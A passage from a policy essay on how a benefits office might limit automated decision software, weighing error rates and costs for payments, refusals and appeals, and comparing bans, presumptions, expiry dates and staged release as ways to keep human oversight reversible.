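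The office could look for a narrower reason by separating payments from refusals. Suppose the software would refuse 3,000 of the 8,000 requests, 360 of them wrongly, and pay the other 5,000, 200 of them wrongly. Under the statute, the software makes those 5,000 payments itself and an officer decides the other 3,000 requests. If officers correct wrong results and overturn right ones at the same rates as before, wrong refusals fall from 360 to 216 and wrong payments rise from 200 to 279. The total is 495 errors, compared with 800 when officers decided every request. At £15 for each case an officer decides, the office still saves £267,000 a year.

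Software may pay a claim without an officer because a claimant who gets what she asked for has no grievance that anyone needs to hear. That reason doesn't extend to refusals, appeals or rules. Taxpayers lose a little from the extra wrong payments, and an office with less money or more fraud might choose a different limit.

Appeals are harder, because keeping people in charge means more claimants get wrong decisions. Suppose a tribunal member who hears the claimant and works from a file organised by AI gets 7% of cases wrong and costs £200 per case. Compared with full automation, the office spends an extra £390,000 a year and gets 20 more appeals wrong. Anyone who thinks claimants are entitled to have a person hear them has to accept those 20 errors or find a way to reduce them.

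The human tribunal's extra errors may matter less than they seem to, because the 6% error rate comes from ordinary cases, and an automated appeals system may share the faults of the system that made the original decisions. Robodebt repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The human tribunal adds 200 errors over ten years, but it would prevent more errors than it caused if it exposed one such flaw early enough to spare 500 claimants. Software from an unrelated supplier might also expose the flaw, so this is a stronger argument for an independent appeal than for a human one. The claim to a human hearing still has to rest on who is entitled to decide, and people who reject that claim would have good reason to automate appeals under these figures.

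### The price of a way back

The office could keep these choices reversible by having officers decide 5% of entitlements and 10% of hardship requests without seeing the software's answer. It would then compare the officers' decisions with the software's and settle any differences before paying. This would keep the officers in practice and give the office its own measure of the software's errors. It would cost about £92,000 a year, less than 5% of what the office saves by automating.

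The 5% sample would not keep enough officers in place to take over if the software failed. If an officer takes half an hour to assess each entitlement, 100,000 entitlements need about 31 full-time staff, while the sample needs fewer than two. The office would need a way to cover the gap, such as a legal power to go on paying each household its last correct amount for three months while former officers returned.

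A rehearsal would show whether the plan worked. One week without the software would mean about 1,900 calculations, enough to occupy 24 officers. If the office couldn't find 24 people who knew the rules, it would find out during a planned week in June rather than during an emergency.

### Four ways of writing the limit

A flat ban is the easiest limit to understand and the hardest to wear away by small steps. It suits function 6, where the point is to keep the power to change everything else, and it could also cover the final ruling in appeals. Its main weakness, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, is that the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, particularly if other countries don't adopt them. A failing ban usually still looks intact on paper. Signs of failure would be tribunal members who sign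 60 rulings a day, rulings from different members that share the same odd phrases, or a supplier's update that switches on a new function nobody at the office chose.

With a presumption, people do the work unless whoever wants to automate it makes the case for an exception. That suits hardship requests, because the office can make an exception for clear payments without reopening the question of refusals. But each exception makes the next one easier to justify. An office should be worried if it has considered 40 proposed exceptions and allowed them all, or if the exceptions now cover most requests.

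An expiry date makes permission lapse unless someone renews it. Without one, a bad arrangement can survive because withdrawing a power normally takes effort and nobody gets around to it. Renewal also lets people who had no say in the original decision have one later. The office might authorize the entitlement software for three years at a time. But renewal means little if refusing has become impossible. The warning sign is a renewal report that covers the cost of going back to officers at length but leaves out the software's errors.

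Staged release reduces human involvement as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's prescribing pilot. It works well when an office doesn't yet know how a system will behave, and it limits the damage if the system behaves badly. But the office can end up moving through the stages on schedule, regardless of the evidence. This has happened if it lowers an accuracy target after missing it, or if no system ever returns to an earlier stage. The office should write down in advance what would return a system to an earlier stage, such as a month in which officers find that more than 9% of sampled hardship decisions were wrong.

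Staged release also leads to full automation if no final stage is set, because every good result is a reason to move to the next stage. The office therefore has to set the final stage before it starts. For hardship requests, the software could progress from advising officers to paying claimants without approval, but it would never be allowed to refuse them, however good its record.
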